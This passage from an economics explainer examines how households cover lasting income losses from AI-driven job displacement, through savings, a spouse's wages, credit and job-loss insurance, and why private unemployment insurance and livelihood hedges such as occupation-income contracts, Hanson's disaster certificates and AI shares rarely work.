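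For a household that used to take home $5,000 a month, the results imply a loss of about $34,600 in after-tax wages. Government benefits replaced $22,800 of that, and the household covered the remaining $11,800.

| Response | Share of the remaining loss | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing on savings, or saving less | 49% | $5,800 |
| Cutting spending | 30% | $3,600 |
| Money from family and friends, and other income | 10% | $1,150 |
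| Higher pay for the spouse | 7% | $800 |
| Borrowing more or repaying less | 5% | $500 |

The shares add up to almost exactly the whole loss, so the researchers probably found every important response. The size of each share is less certain. Among customers with no accounts at other banks, spending cuts covered 40% of the loss and savings 38%.

The spending cut in the Danish study, 30% of the loss, is smaller than a pass-through of 0.64 would imply, but the study covers only two years. The job losers' wage gap was then still almost half its original size. Households that had been drawing on savings in the hope of recovery would have to cut spending further if their wages never recovered.

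**Savings.** Many American families have little saved. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported in May that 63% of adults would cover an unexpected $400 expense with cash or its equivalent. *Emergency Fund Statistics 2026* (2026) reports from the same survey that 55% had emergency savings worth three months of expenses, while 30% could not cover three months by any means. Only 38% could meet an expense of $5,000 or more from savings. The Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments* chapter shows that the shares with $400 in cash and with a three-month fund are both lower than in 2021.

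Three months of expenses is a sensible reserve for a short spell without work. For a household that spends $4,000 a month, that is $12,000. If the 50-year-old used this reserve to cover half of the $20,000 yearly pay gap, it would last little more than a year. Covering half the gap until retirement would take about $119,000 in savings at the start.

The Danish households with few liquid assets cut their spending much more than those with plenty. Households that received a large lump-sum severance payment also kept their spending closer to its old level for the whole two years, even though their incomes after the layoff followed much the same path as those of other households.

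**A spouse's work.** When Danish workers were laid off, their spouses' extra earnings covered only 7% of the loss. The increase came entirely from spouses who already had jobs, and the share of spouses working did not rise significantly. Andersen and colleagues note that Landais and Spinnewijn found a similarly limited response in Sweden. Hendren found that Americans over 50 were more likely to have a spouse start work when they thought their own job was at risk, so studies that start at the layoff may miss some of the adjustment.

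A second wage helps a family mainly because it continues when the first is lost, and less because the spouse can work more. In the families that Blundell and colleagues studied, 69% of wives had jobs in 1980 and 77% in 1992. A couple in which both partners already work full time loses a smaller share of its income when one is laid off, but the other can't work many more hours.

**Borrowing and home equity.** Nearly two thirds of the Danish workers who lost their jobs owned their homes, and Denmark has a well-developed mortgage market. But the researchers found no increase in borrowing against home equity, the part of a home's value that the owner has paid off. A few households moved to mortgages with lower monthly payments. Others fell behind on their debts, and the share with overdue loans rose half a percentage point from around 5%. Andersen and his co-authors cite DeFusco and Mondragon,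 who show that many unemployed Americans want to refinance their mortgages but cannot because they have no job.

Easier credit would do little to protect households from a permanent loss. In Kaplan and Violante's two model economies, which had the same average wealth, free access to credit did not change the true share of permanent shocks that households avoided.

**Putting off large purchases.** A family can run an old car for another year. Blundell and colleagues found signs of this among families with little wealth. Their pass-through of transitory shocks was 0.29 for nondurable spending and 0.37 with durables such as cars and furniture included, which means purchases of durables fell more sharply. Delay works only for a while, because cars and boilers wear out. The Danish households also made cuts that delay cannot explain. Their grocery spending fell by about the same percentage as their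 total spending, which dropped 6% at first. They kept paying their utility bills but cut back hard on restaurants and bars.

**Family help.** Money from relatives does little to protect the average family. When Blundell and colleagues removed it from their measure of income, the pass-through of permanent shocks fell only from 0.64 to 0.62. If relatives had been absorbing much of the loss, the figure would have fallen further, as it did when they removed taxes and benefits. The 10% in the Danish table is higher, but it may include money from selling belongings, and its margin of error includes zero.

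### Who in AI-exposed jobs has a cushion

Many of the people whose work AI could change most are fairly well placed to cope with losing a job. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations covering 96% of the US workforce on four equally weighted factors: the typical worker's net liquid wealth (easily accessible savings minus unsecured debt), how well the occupation's skills transfer to other work, how many jobs there are nearby, and the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score. They then compared these scores with a standard estimate of how much of each occupation's work language models could affect.

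Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Savings explain much of this, as liquid wealth has a correlation of 0.59 with exposure, the strongest of the four components of adaptive capacity. Marketing managers, web designers and financial analysts rank near the top for capacity to adapt. Accountants and computer programmers are closer to the middle of the exposed group, because their skills are more specialized or their workforce is older.

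Another 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of the workforce, have high exposure and a capacity score in the bottom quarter. Most are clerical workers, including 2.5 million general office clerks and 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants, whose occupation scores higher on capacity than only 14% of the workforce. These workers resemble the low-wealth families in the older survey data, whose spending fell even after temporary losses.

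The scores rank workers against each other, so they don't measure how long anyone's savings would last. A financial analyst near the top has more savings than most people, but those savings might last one year or ten. People with good salaries also have more to lose. Manning and Aguirre cite research by Braga in which displaced workers with bachelor's degrees took wage cuts of 20%, compared with 3% for people who had not finished high school. The scores are also averages for whole occupations, and some marketing managers have large debts and no savings.

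### When the buffers fail together

These estimates all describe a family that suffers a setback while most others carry on as before. Kaplan and Violante's simulated economy has no recessions. Before measuring pass-through, Blundell and his co-authors remove the changes in income and spending that all families share in a given year, and those shared by people with the same education. When they left education out of that step, the pass-through rose from 0.64 to 0.71. This modest difference suggests that families have less protection when a whole group's income moves at once.

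A second wage is the clearest example of protection that weakens when job losses are correlated. Suppose each partner has a 2% chance of a lasting job loss in a given year. If the risks are independent, both partners lose their jobs in 0.04% of couples that year. If the correlation between the two losses is 0.2, both do in 0.43% of couples, about 11 times as many. The correlation may be much higher for partners who work for the same employer or in the same trade. Andersen and colleagues left couples at the same firm out of their main sample because shared shocks would have made it harder to estimate how spouses respond, though including other excluded groups made little difference to their results.

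The amount a household can borrow against its home can shrink just as quickly. Danish lenders will usually advance up to 80% of a home's value on a mortgage, so someone with a $300,000 house and a $200,000 mortgage could borrow another $40,000. If local layoffs cut the house's price by 15%, the mortgage limit would fall to $204,000, leaving $4,000 to borrow. A lender might refuse even that if the owner had no wage.

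Jobs and house prices are most likely to fall together in places that depend on a few employers. Manning and Aguirre find that the share of clerical workers who are exposed to AI and poorly placed to cope with job loss is highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and government offices employ many of them. But their share is below 7% even in the worst-affected area, so cuts to these jobs alone would probably not cause a local housing market to collapse. The danger would be greater if better-paid professionals nearby lost work too.

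Relatives in the same town or trade may need help themselves, and people who sell their cars when their neighbors do too will get less for them. Financial wealth could also shrink. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar 2026) models an economy in which households save to protect themselves against lost earnings. In the bleaker of its two scenarios, presented as a stress test, automation makes old equipment obsolete and few people own the machines that replace workers, leaving spending and total savings lower than they would be without automation. In the other, with stronger productivity gains and wider ownership, spending and savings both rise.

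Skills that transfer easily to other jobs also lose their value if AI makes them redundant in many occupations at once. Manning and Aguirre raise this possibility about their own index. The marketing manager's high score rests on the assumption that other firms will still be hiring people to do similar work.

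## Why can people not buy insurance against losing their job?

Private insurance against job loss is rare, though workers should want it because savings, a spouse's wage and credit leave much of a lasting loss of income uncovered. In 1997, only 2% of American workers had private insurance on top of public unemployment benefits, according to *Choice in Insurance Markets* (Hendren, Landais and Spinnewijn, 2021).

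Hendren gives the fullest explanation in his 2017 study, which found that people cut their food spending before they lost their jobs. He argues that workers know so much more than insurers about their own risk that no company could profitably sell job-loss insurance at any price.

### What workers know

The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey of people over 50, asks workers for the percent chance that they will lose their job in the next 12 months. Hendren compared 26,640 answers with what happened afterward. The answers were much too high on average, at 15.7%, when only 3.1% of the workers lost their jobs. But people who gave higher numbers did lose their jobs more often. Among those who answered zero, 1.9% lost their jobs within a year, and the risk was about 0.8 percentage points higher for each additional ten points in the answer.

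This pattern held among workers of similar age, occupation, industry, pay and length of service, and sellers of job-loss cover have generally used less information than that to set prices. Most of the pattern remained even when he compared the same person's answers in different years. Much of what workers know is therefore probably recent news, such as a lost contract or a quarrel with a manager, which an application form would not capture.

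The survey covers older workers, but Americans under 50 also cut their food spending before losing their jobs, by about as much as everyone else, so younger workers probably also sense that they might lose their jobs.

### How the price climbs

Suppose 1,000 workers look identical to an insurer, but they have different risks of losing their jobs and each knows their own risk. Each can buy a policy that pays $10,000 if they lose their job, and those who keep their jobs pay the premium at the end of the year. For a worker with probability p of losing their job, the fair price per dollar of cover is p/(1 − p).

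| Workers | Chance of job loss | Fair price | Price that covers this group and everyone riskier | Markup this group must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1% | $101 | $309 | 206% |
| 200 | 4% | $417 | $830 | 99% |
| 100 | 15% | $1,765 | $1,765 | 0% |

Suppose each of 1,000 workers would pay up to 60% more than their own fair price. The insurer breaks even at $309 if all of them buy, but the safest 700 would pay at most $162, so they stay out. Without them the insurer has to charge $830. The middle 200 would pay at most $667, so they leave too, and the insurer is left with 100 customers paying $1,765 each.

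Insurance can fail even for this last group. If ten of the 100 already knew they would lose their jobs, the other 90 would face an average risk of 5.6%, and $1,765 would be three times the fair price for them.

Hendren calls the markup factor in this example the pooled price ratio:

T(p) = E[P | P ≥ p] / (1 − E[P | P ≥ p]) × (1 − p)/p

E[P | P ≥ p] is the average risk of everyone whose risk is at least p. The ratio T is 3.06 for the safest group, a markup of 206%. A market can exist only if some workers would pay a higher markup than their own T implies.

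### What people would pay, and what they would have to pay

Because this insurance has no market price, Hendren estimated what workers would pay for it from household spending. Food spending falls by 7% to 10% when someone becomes unemployed. Workers already have about 20% of the information about a job loss a year ahead and have cut spending accordingly, so he divided the fall by 0.8, which gives a full effect of 8% to 13%. He then multiplied this by the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar gains value as spending falls. At a common value of 2, workers would pay a markup of 16% to 26%.

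His other method uses the 2.7% fall in food spending one to two years before unemployment. People get only about 10% of the information about their job loss in that period, so being certain of it would cut their spending by nearly 30%, which implies a markup of around 60%. The rate at which spouses took jobs when a worker's risk of job loss rose gives a similar figure. Both figures could be too high, since people who fear a layoff may also expect lower pay if they keep their job.

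The markup that workers would have to accept is larger. It averages at least 70% by a cautious estimate that relies mainly on how well the survey answers predicted job loss. A fuller estimate, which assumes a particular pattern of errors in the answers, is that no market could exist at a markup below 336%. The equivalent markups for people whom insurers reject because of existing health conditions are 42% in life insurance, 66% in disability insurance and 83% in long-term care insurance.

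The usual defenses against adverse selection do not help much. With a six-month waiting period, the cautious estimate is still 58%. Selling only to people with at least five years in their job raises it to 110%, because a few hidden bad risks increase the cost of a very safe pool by a larger proportion. Abolishing public unemployment benefits might triple what people would pay, but that would still be below 300%.

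The claim that no price could work depends mostly on the 336% estimate, and therefore on the assumed pattern of errors. The cautious estimate is much closer to what some people might pay. With risk aversion of 3 instead of 2, the food-spending method gives a markup of 87%.

A market could also exist if workers overestimated their risk, because they would then overpay for cover. Hendren calculates that they would have to think job loss 5.7 times as likely as it is. He gets this by dividing 430% by 75%, but his own condition compares the pooled price ratio of 4.3 with a total willingness to pay of 1.75 times the fair price, which gives about 2.5. Insurers might therefore sell more policies to workers with exaggerated worries about AI than his figure suggests.

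### Why moral hazard is not enough

Moral hazard is a more familiar explanation, but Hendren, following a 1979 argument by Steven Shavell, shows that it can't explain the absence of a market by itself. People with generous cover may work less hard to keep a job or find another, but hardly anyone would risk a job for a policy that pays $100. The worker's gain from insurance grows in proportion to the benefit b, while the cost of changed behavior grows roughly with b², so the gain is larger for a small enough policy. Moral hazard therefore limits how much cover companies can sell. Adverse selection is a problem even for a $100 policy, because the riskiest people are the keenest to buy it.

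Administrative costs weaken Shavell's argument in practice. If a worker has a 3% chance of losing their job in a year and would accept a 20% markup on $1,000 of cover, the insurer would receive about $6 above expected claims, which would hardly cover the cost of a letter and a phone call.

### What happened to the products

Two American companies tested the market in the years Hendren studied. PayCheck Guardian began selling policies in 2008 and stopped in 2009, and industry consultants blamed buyers who knew their own situation better than the insurer did. His source is a New York Times article. According to a blog post about what appears to be the same article, by DaveinHackensack (2009), *Sometimes You're lucky to have Your Business Idea Shot Down*, the entrepreneur John Hartline opened a job-loss insurance business in spring 2008 and made customers wait four months before they could claim.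 In April 2009 his reinsurer, Munich American Reassurance, forced him to stop writing new policies. (A reinsurer is a company that insures insurers.)

The blogger attributes this to adverse selection, but the country was also in its worst recession in decades, and a reinsurer might have withdrawn even if every customer had been an average risk.

IncomeAssure, which the Assura Group launched in 2011 with Great American as the insurer, lasted longer. It topped up state unemployment benefits to half of a worker's previous wage for up to 24 weeks. Buyers had to be full-time employees with at least six months in the job and no unemployment in the previous two years, according to American Banker's *United Nations FCU Offers Private Unemployment Insurance*. The company also turned away people with good reason to expect a layoff, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Insurance helps with being out of work*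 reported. An executive earning $90,000 in New Jersey would have paid $42.75 a month if they worked in health care and $186.80 if they worked in construction.

The newspaper also gives a quote for a Pennsylvania executive earning $100,000: $113.37 a month for cover that would pay $1,684 a month. The policy would cost $1,360 a year and pay at most about $9,300. To break even, the buyer would need about a 15% chance of being laid off and then spending the full 24 weeks out of work. At the 3.1% rate in the retirement survey, the premium was nearly five times the fair price, and Hendren roughly calculates that IncomeAssure's markups were above 500%.

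The company selling IncomeAssure laid off four of its six staff in October 2011, two months after sales began. By 2016 IncomeAssure had about 1,000 policyholders and had paid more than $1 million in claims, and in late 2018 it closed to new customers, according to The American Genius. David Sterling, who ran the firm that issued the policies, blamed the cost of making people aware of them. He may well be right, but a price several times the fair one would also put off most buyers.

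A smaller product, SafetyNet, paid a lump sum of $750 to $9,000 and did not cover job losses in the first 90 days. Finder now lists both IncomeAssure and SafetyNet as closed to new customers.

Job-loss insurance is still sold mainly as an add-on to other products. TruStage offers borrowers Payment Guard Advantage when they take out a loan. According to Polly, the policy is available in 24 states and the District of Columbia, starts after 30 days, and excludes self-employed and contract workers. In India, insurers sell job-loss cover as an add-on, according to a November report by the Hindi-language news outlet Patrika (2026).

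Selling job-loss insurance with a loan probably improves the pool of buyers, because people apply when they want money for a kitchen or a car and may not be thinking about layoffs. Even so, Hendren cites a 1998 study by Christine Bach that found adverse selection in insurance covering mortgage payments after a job loss.

Employers could insure whole workforces, and they often know as much as their staff about coming cuts. Few offer such insurance, perhaps because generous severance might weaken effort or attract the wrong applicants, and because a firm's layoffs tend to come together, when it can least afford to pay.

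### Sweden's voluntary top-up

Sweden lets workers choose how much unemployment insurance to hold, so it is one of the few places where economists can observe people buying it. *Risk-based Selection in Unemployment Insurance* (Landais, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) links the choices of all Swedish workers to their unemployment records for 2002 to 2009. Everyone with enough recent work qualified for a flat benefit of 320 kronor a day (about $35), a little under 20% of the median wage. Workers who had paid into the voluntary scheme for the previous 12 months got 80% of their old earnings instead, up to a cap.

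Until 2007 the top-up cost about 100 kronor a month, less a 40% tax credit, and the price was almost the same for everyone. About 86% of workers bought it, and they were 2.3 times as likely to be unemployed as those who didn't.

Landais and colleagues attribute 25% to 30% of this difference to riskier people choosing the cover and the rest to moral hazard. By that estimate, buyers would have been roughly a third more likely to be unemployed even without the extra benefit. A sharp price rise in 2007 allowed a more direct test. Workers who then dropped the top-up had a 20% to 40% higher risk of unemployment than those who had never bought it, although both groups now had only the basic benefit.

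Sweden's scheme has survived adverse selection, partly because it is subsidized. Before 2007 the premium covered only 31% of the extra cost of the better plan. In the example with 1,000 workers, the same subsidy would lower the price from the break-even $309 to $96. That is below the $101 fair price for the safest group, so every worker would gain by buying and none would leave the pool.

The subsidy can't be the whole explanation, because the 2007 increase removed it and demand did not fall much. Landais and colleagues estimate that 83% of workers would still buy at the price where an extra buyer costs the state nothing. This seems at odds with the American finding that no price would work.

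Swedes probably have more to gain from their top-up, though, than IncomeAssure's customers did. Even with its cap, the Swedish top-up adds a good deal to a low flat benefit, while IncomeAssure only raised benefits from 30% or 40% of previous pay to 50%. Many Swedes also joined through funds that trade unions had set up, and may have stayed out of habit. The Swedish state pays whatever premiums don't cover, and no private seller has that support.

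The standard remedy for adverse selection is to require everyone to buy insurance, so that nobody can leave the pool. The Swedish evidence supports compulsory minimum cover but not compulsory full cover. People who decline the top-up value it at less than the cost of insuring them, largely because better benefits would lead them to spend more time unemployed. Forcing them to buy it would make the country worse off by the study's measure, which leaves out the value of redistributing money to people in risky jobs.

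Hendren and colleagues conclude that letting people choose how much insurance to buy is worthwhile when they differ widely in how much they value extra cover, but that it needs large subsidies and simple options to work. Poor choices are a particular danger with AI, because someone who underestimates the threat to their occupation would turn down cover they will need.

Swedish unions also sell private insurance for income above the public cap, and about half the active labor force had it in 2017. The cover comes with a membership that people want for other reasons, so the pool includes many who expect to keep their jobs. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions in the United States run a rebuilt system of unemployment benefits and retraining. Hertel-Fernandez wants the system to strengthen unions as well as protect workers. A union scheme could also improve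 the pool, as in Sweden, if members joined for reasons other than fear of a layoff.

### A policy against AI

In May 2025 the London company Singularity announced SingularityShield, which it described as the first income insurance for workers who lose their jobs to AI (Singularity, 2025). It promised up to half of a worker's take-home pay for three, six or 12 months. It would pay only if the worker lost the job involuntarily and the company's AI-Displacement Risk Index for that occupation crossed an agreed threshold. The index was to combine more than 250 signals, including company filings, earnings calls, layoff notices and executives' posts on social media.

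This is a form of parametric cover, meaning insurance that pays when a published index crosses a threshold. The insurer does not have to prove that AI caused a particular layoff. But this design creates basis risk, the gap between what a contract pays and what its holder loses. A translator who lost work to AI before the index for translators crossed the threshold would get nothing. The seller also controlled the index and so had an interest in keeping it below the threshold.

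The index wouldn't have prevented adverse selection either, because two translators with the same score can know very different things about their own employers. The payout was also small compared with a lasting loss. The 50-year-old who used to earn $60,000, and took home perhaps $48,000, would have received $24,000 from the longest policy, a tenth of the $239,000 loss.

There seems to be no public record that any insurer underwrote the policy or that anyone bought it. Singularity said that established insurers backed the policy but named none. The insurance trade site Artemis reported in *Artificial intelligence taken your job?* that the company "will partner" with insurers, which suggests that it had not yet done so. The announcement also claimed backing from the start-up investor Y Combinator, but the company in Y Combinator's directory entry *Singularity* builds counter-weapon systems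 in Los Angeles.

### When everyone claims at once

If a law made everyone buy job-loss insurance, adverse selection would disappear, but an insurer could still go bankrupt if too many customers lost their jobs together. This aggregate risk looks small in the retirement survey, where differences between years explain only 0.19% of the variation in who lost a job. Hendren concludes that this risk can't account for the missing market.

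But 0.19% serves as the correlation ρ in the pooling formula. It implies that the yearly rate of job loss typically differed from its 3.1% average by about 0.75 percentage points. That would raise or lower an insurer's claims by about a quarter, which the insurer can plan for.

Suppose an insurer sells 100,000 policies that each pay $25,000 when the customer loses their job. In a normal year 3% of customers claim, which costs the insurer $75 million. It collects $90 million by charging $900 a policy and holds another $60 million in reserve. That is enough to pay 6,000 claims, twice the normal number, and a typical bad year would bring fewer than 4,000. If AI pushed the job-loss rate to 10%, the insurer would owe $250 million and fall $100 million short.

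He points out that an insurer could avoid aggregate risk by tying its contracts to the national unemployment rate, so that it covered only an individual's own bad luck. That is sensible for ordinary layoffs, but it would exclude the widespread job losses that make AI frightening. SingularityShield, by contrast, would have paid only once AI had visibly damaged a whole occupation, so its claims would have come in clusters.

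An insurer that sells one-year policies can also protect itself by not renewing them. Munich American did something similar to Hartline when it ended new sales in 2009. The insurer survives, but workers lose their cover once the danger becomes obvious. A bookkeeper who buys a policy this year may find next year that no one will insure bookkeepers. Longer contracts would fix that by locking in the price, but the insurer would then owe the full cost of a lasting change.

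A reinsurer can take on part of this risk. In the example, it might agree to pay claims 5,001 through 10,000. The insurer would then owe $125 million in the bad year and stay solvent. If the chance of such a year were 2%, the reinsurer's expected cost would be $2.5 million a year, or $25 a policy. It would charge more than that, because it has to keep $125 million available and nobody has a good estimate of how likely such a year is.

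Reinsurers can absorb large losses because they also cover hurricanes and earthquakes, which have nothing to do with layoffs. That works for a shock to one industry or country, but much less well for a worldwide shock.

The pandemic showed how quickly losses can exceed what private insurers can cover. Hartwig (2021) told the US Senate that business interruptions could cost up to $1 trillion a month, more than 200 times the monthly premiums for all commercial property insurance. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that insurers may also lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026).

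A government can cover larger losses than a reinsurer because it can borrow for decades and tax people outside the insurance pool. It could pay all claims above a set level and charge insurers a fee for this guarantee. If the fee were too low, insurers would sell cover too cheaply, leaving taxpayers to pay the excess claims in bad years.

The federal government backs up American unemployment insurance by lending to states that run out of money. A Great Recession forecast posted by the worker-advocacy group NELP (2015) suggested that as many as 19 states could have trouble paying benefits in 2009 or 2010. Michigan, South Carolina and Indiana had already taken or applied for loans.

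The government could lend private insurers the money to cover a temporary wave of claims. After a lasting fall in the demand for labor, it would have to give them the money instead, and they would do little more than collect premiums and process claims.

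## Could shares or other financial contracts hedge a worker's income?

An insurer that covers individual jobs has to consider what each customer knows about their own risk and how coverage might change their behavior. A worker could instead buy a hedge, an asset that rises in value when the worker's labor loses value. Its payoff depends on a share price or a published statistic, so nobody has to check why the holder lost a job, and the holder gains nothing by staying unemployed. The weakness is basis risk, the chance that the price or statistic won't move when the holder's pay does.

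### Contracts on an occupation's income

The economist Robert Shiller proposed the most direct hedge, "macro markets" in which people would trade long-term claims on the incomes of whole countries or occupations. His book *The New Financial Order* describes livelihood insurance, a version that a worker could buy. In Shiller's example, a biochemist is deciding whether to specialize in recombinant DNA, a field that might grow or decline. The policy would pay if the average income of people who had started out in the field fell below a set level, whatever the cause.

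The average income used to set payouts has to cover everyone who started in the field, including those who later left it. If bookkeeping collapsed, the few remaining bookkeepers might still earn good money, and an average of only their pay would hide the collapse. If most former bookkeepers found equally good work elsewhere, the wider average would barely move, and few of them would need a payout.

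Shiller also wanted part of the payout to depend on the holder's own income. The law professor Michael Abramowicz, in *Toward Livelihood Insurance*, would drop that part because it brings back adverse selection and moral hazard. His contract's payout depends only on the group's income. For example, it might pay a dollar for every dollar that restaurant workers' average income falls below 90% of its starting level. If the average went from $25,000 to $20,000, each contract would pay $2,500, even to a waiter whose pay had risen.

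Suppose that when the 50-year-old's pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000, the average for the same occupation fell from $60,000 to $45,000. A contract with a 20% threshold, which Abramowicz thinks might be reasonable for a new product, would pay $3,000 a year. Shiller's policy, as Abramowicz reads it, would pay half the whole decline in the average once it crossed the threshold, or $7,500. The worker could buy several contracts to make up the full $20,000, but none of them would pay anything if the average fell by only 15%.

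Past technologies would rarely have triggered such a contract. In the patent study by Kogan and colleagues, high exposure to labor-saving technology cut average earnings over five years by less than 3%, because some workers lost a great deal and most lost little. Abramowicz doubts that the personal nature of most workers' risks explains why livelihood insurance doesn't exist. The patent evidence suggests that it explains a good deal, at least for earlier technologies. His contract would work much better against a machine that replaced most of an occupation within a few years. Young people whom nobody hires would still get nothing, since they never enter the average.

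A one-year contract covers only one year's fall in income, because the next year's contract starts from the new, lower income. The 50-year-old would be covered for only the first of 15 bad years. A career-long contract would cover all 15, but Abramowicz expects it could cost a large part of a year's income up front, which few people would pay for an unfamiliar product.

He also suggests contracts that pay only when an occupation's income falls relative to everyone else's. Sellers would charge less for these, because some occupations gain when others lose and a seller can hold contracts on all of them. They suit scenario (b), where particular occupations lose their value. In scenario (c), where the demand for labor falls in general, everyone's income could drop by half and the contracts would pay nothing. Workers could buy a separate contract on national income, but its sellers would take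 on the aggregate risk that insurers find hardest to bear.

### Why almost nobody trades them

Shiller got further with house prices than with incomes. He and his partners built price indexes for American cities, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange listed futures on them, which let a homeowner lock in a price level. Abramowicz reports that traders held one open contract for New York and four for Los Angeles, on an exchange with more than 86 million open contracts. An earlier scheme in Oak Park, Illinois, insured the value of individual homes. Few owners joined, and it never paid out because prices kept rising.

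Abramowicz sees obstacles on both sides of the market for livelihood contracts. Buyers struggle to see the point of a policy that pays when other people lose income. They will regret the premium in most years, and some expect the government to rescue them anyway. Sellers have little reason to persuade them, because a livelihood contract is a simple bet on a published number. Once one firm has paid to explain it to the public, competitors can copy it and charge less.

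Abramowicz proposes that the government get the market started. It could add an occupation code to tax forms, track each year's members of an occupation even after they change jobs, and publish their average income. It could also run a marketplace where sellers compete, as it does for health insurance, and offer early buyers a temporary discount. More drastically, it could require every worker to hold cover for half of any relative fall in income beyond 20%. Abramowicz expects people to dodge such a rule by buying the cheapest policy available, perhaps the one for undertakers, so he would make brokers legally responsible for choosing a suitable one. He thinks a mandate is politically infeasible.

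The income data would be cheap to produce, since the tax authorities already collect most of it. But the home-price futures failed to attract buyers even with good indexes, a large exchange and a famous economist behind them. Data and a marketplace alone would probably not be enough, so attracting buyers would depend mostly on the subsidy.

Prediction markets sell the closest thing to such a hedge in 2026. Exchanges such as Kalshi list contracts that pay $1 if the official unemployment rate passes a certain level by a certain date. If a contract that pays when the rate passes 8% within the year cost three cents, the 50-year-old could buy $239,000 of cover for $7,170. But a seller has to put up the other 97 cents for each contract, so 10,000 such workers would need sellers willing to risk about $2.3 billion. The cover would last one year. Buying it every year for 15 years at the same price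 would cost $107,550, and the price would jump as soon as unemployment started to rise.

The unemployment rate is also a poor match for one worker's loss. It can fall while employers are cutting jobs, as it did in November, if enough people leave the labor force. A laid-off translator who stopped looking for work would lower the rate and make a payout less likely. These contracts suit a trader betting on the next few jobs reports far better than a worker with 15 years of pay at risk.

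### Assets that pay only if machines take most jobs

The economist Robin Hanson set out a plan for the extreme case on his blog, Overcoming Bias. It starts by defining the disaster precisely, for example as the labor force participation rate falling from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before a fixed date. The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Someone then splits each unit of a broad fund of global shares, bonds and real estate into two certificates, one that becomes a unit of the fund if the disaster happens by the date and another that becomes a unit if it doesn't.

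Say a unit costs $100 and investors see a 10% chance of the disaster within ten years. The two certificates would sell for about $10 and $90 if the fund would be worth about the same either way and nobody demanded extra for bearing risk. Workers would buy the $10 certificates, which would turn into $100 of assets if machines took most jobs. Investors who doubted this would happen would buy the others, getting $100 of assets for $90 if they were right.

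The fund already holds the assets, so a million simultaneous claims can't bankrupt anyone the way they could bankrupt an ordinary insurer. A worker who loses a job before the disaster can also sell the certificate, whose price should rise as the disaster becomes more likely. The trade makes sense for both sides if the workers' counterparties own capital, because they would probably still be rich in a world of cheap machine labor.

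Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk of loss would cost $300 a year, or 1% of the wage. That covers only one year's wages, and a worker whose job never comes back needs many. For the 50-year-old on $60,000, whose future earnings are worth $716,000, insuring against a 1% risk would cost $7,160 a year, or 12% of pay. This premium would fall as retirement approached. A commenter on Overcoming Bias made a similar objection, estimating that a permanent income would require $10 million in assets per person. The reply was that workers could build up their cover slowly.

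The trigger leaves large gaps in coverage. Unemployed people who are looking for work count as part of the labor force, so unemployment could reach the 20% that Dario Amodei has described without moving the participation rate at all. The millions of changes of occupation in McKinsey's 2026 projection would not come close to setting off the trigger either. Hanson's certificates protect only against the most sudden form of scenario (c), although their price might rise somewhat in a lesser crisis.

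The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that "if mass unemployment transforms society in bad ways, you still get hit." Hanson replied that the more people have insurance, the less bad society gets. Both points seem right, but Hanson's depends on millions of people buying insurance. One worker's purchase has no noticeable effect on society, so a worker whose neighbors are uninsured would get the payout but still face the harm Mowshowitz describes.

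Another commenter asked why anyone should expect a payout if machine owners had become powerful enough to take over the government. The answer on the blog was that "Capitalists tend to prefer to enforce property rights," and that relying on the goodwill of voters is riskier. That is reasonable if the upheaval stays within the law, but it leaves out the possibility that a government would tax payouts heavily to support the uninsured, or deny help to the insured. Abramowicz raises the second possibility as a reason people don't insure against pandemics.

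Hanson admits that he has yet to persuade anyone worried about AI to pursue the plan. He thinks regulations may prevent selling such certificates to workers, and that most of the effort might go into changing those regulations.

### Shares in AI companies

Hedging with shares requires no new market, since anyone with a brokerage account can buy them. The idea has become something of a joke on Wall Street, where several people told Axios for *AI bubble fears leave Wall Street at odds with workers* (2025) that workers should invest as a hedge against losing their livelihoods.

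Whether that works depends on how share prices and the value of a worker's future pay move together. If H is the value of future earnings, the holding of shares that makes total wealth vary least is

S = −H × cov(pay, shares) / var(shares)

Here cov measures how much the two values change together, and var measures how much the share price varies. If the worker's future pay typically loses 1% of its value when AI shares gain 10%, the ratio is −0.1, and a worker with $716,000 of future earnings would hold $71,600 of AI shares. If pay instead gains 1%, the formula gives −$71,600, and the worker would have to sell shares short, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.

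Economists have disagreed for decades about whether wages and share prices move together or in opposite directions. Marianne Baxter and Urban Jermann found in 1997 that wages and profits within a country moved together so closely over the long run that workers should bet against their own country's stock market. Hanno Lustig and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh later found nearly the opposite for the United States, where good news for share prices tended to be bad news for the value of future wages. Neither study concerns a technology that replaces labor on a large scale. Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026) suggests that the same AI risk now affects both people's portfolios and their earning power, and that the two may offset each other to some degree.

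Even if AI shares rise when a worker's income falls, the worker would need a large holding to hedge the loss. The table shows how much a worker would need in AI shares for the gain to match the $239,000 loss, and how much the same holding would lose if the shares halved instead.

| What AI shares do | Holding that gains $239,000 | Loss if the shares halve instead |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 50% | $478,000 | $239,000 |
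| Triple | $119,500 | $59,750 |
| Rise fivefold | $59,750 | $29,875 |

A worker who prepared for a 50% rise would therefore risk losing as much on the shares as on the job. Because the gains would be taxed, the worker would need to hold even more shares.

Few households have that much. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of family finances, the median family's net worth was about $193,000, including its home. About 58% of families owned shares, directly or through retirement accounts, and their median holding was about $52,000. If all of that were in AI companies and their share prices tripled, the gain would be $104,000, less than half of the 50-year-old's loss. A 50% rise would add $26,000. Most people own funds that hold many kinds of company. If AI companies made up a third of the fund and their shares tripled, the gain would be about $35,000.

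Shares made up a record 45% of American households' financial assets, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans' record stock exposure raises questions for advisors* (2025), but a minority of households owns most of them. Bayraktar also notes this pattern in the Federal Reserve's wealth accounts. The national total therefore makes share ownership look more widespread than it is. The clerical workers whom Manning and Aguirre found to be both exposed to AI and short of savings particularly need a hedge but have little money to buy one.

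### What the hedge costs, and how it could fail

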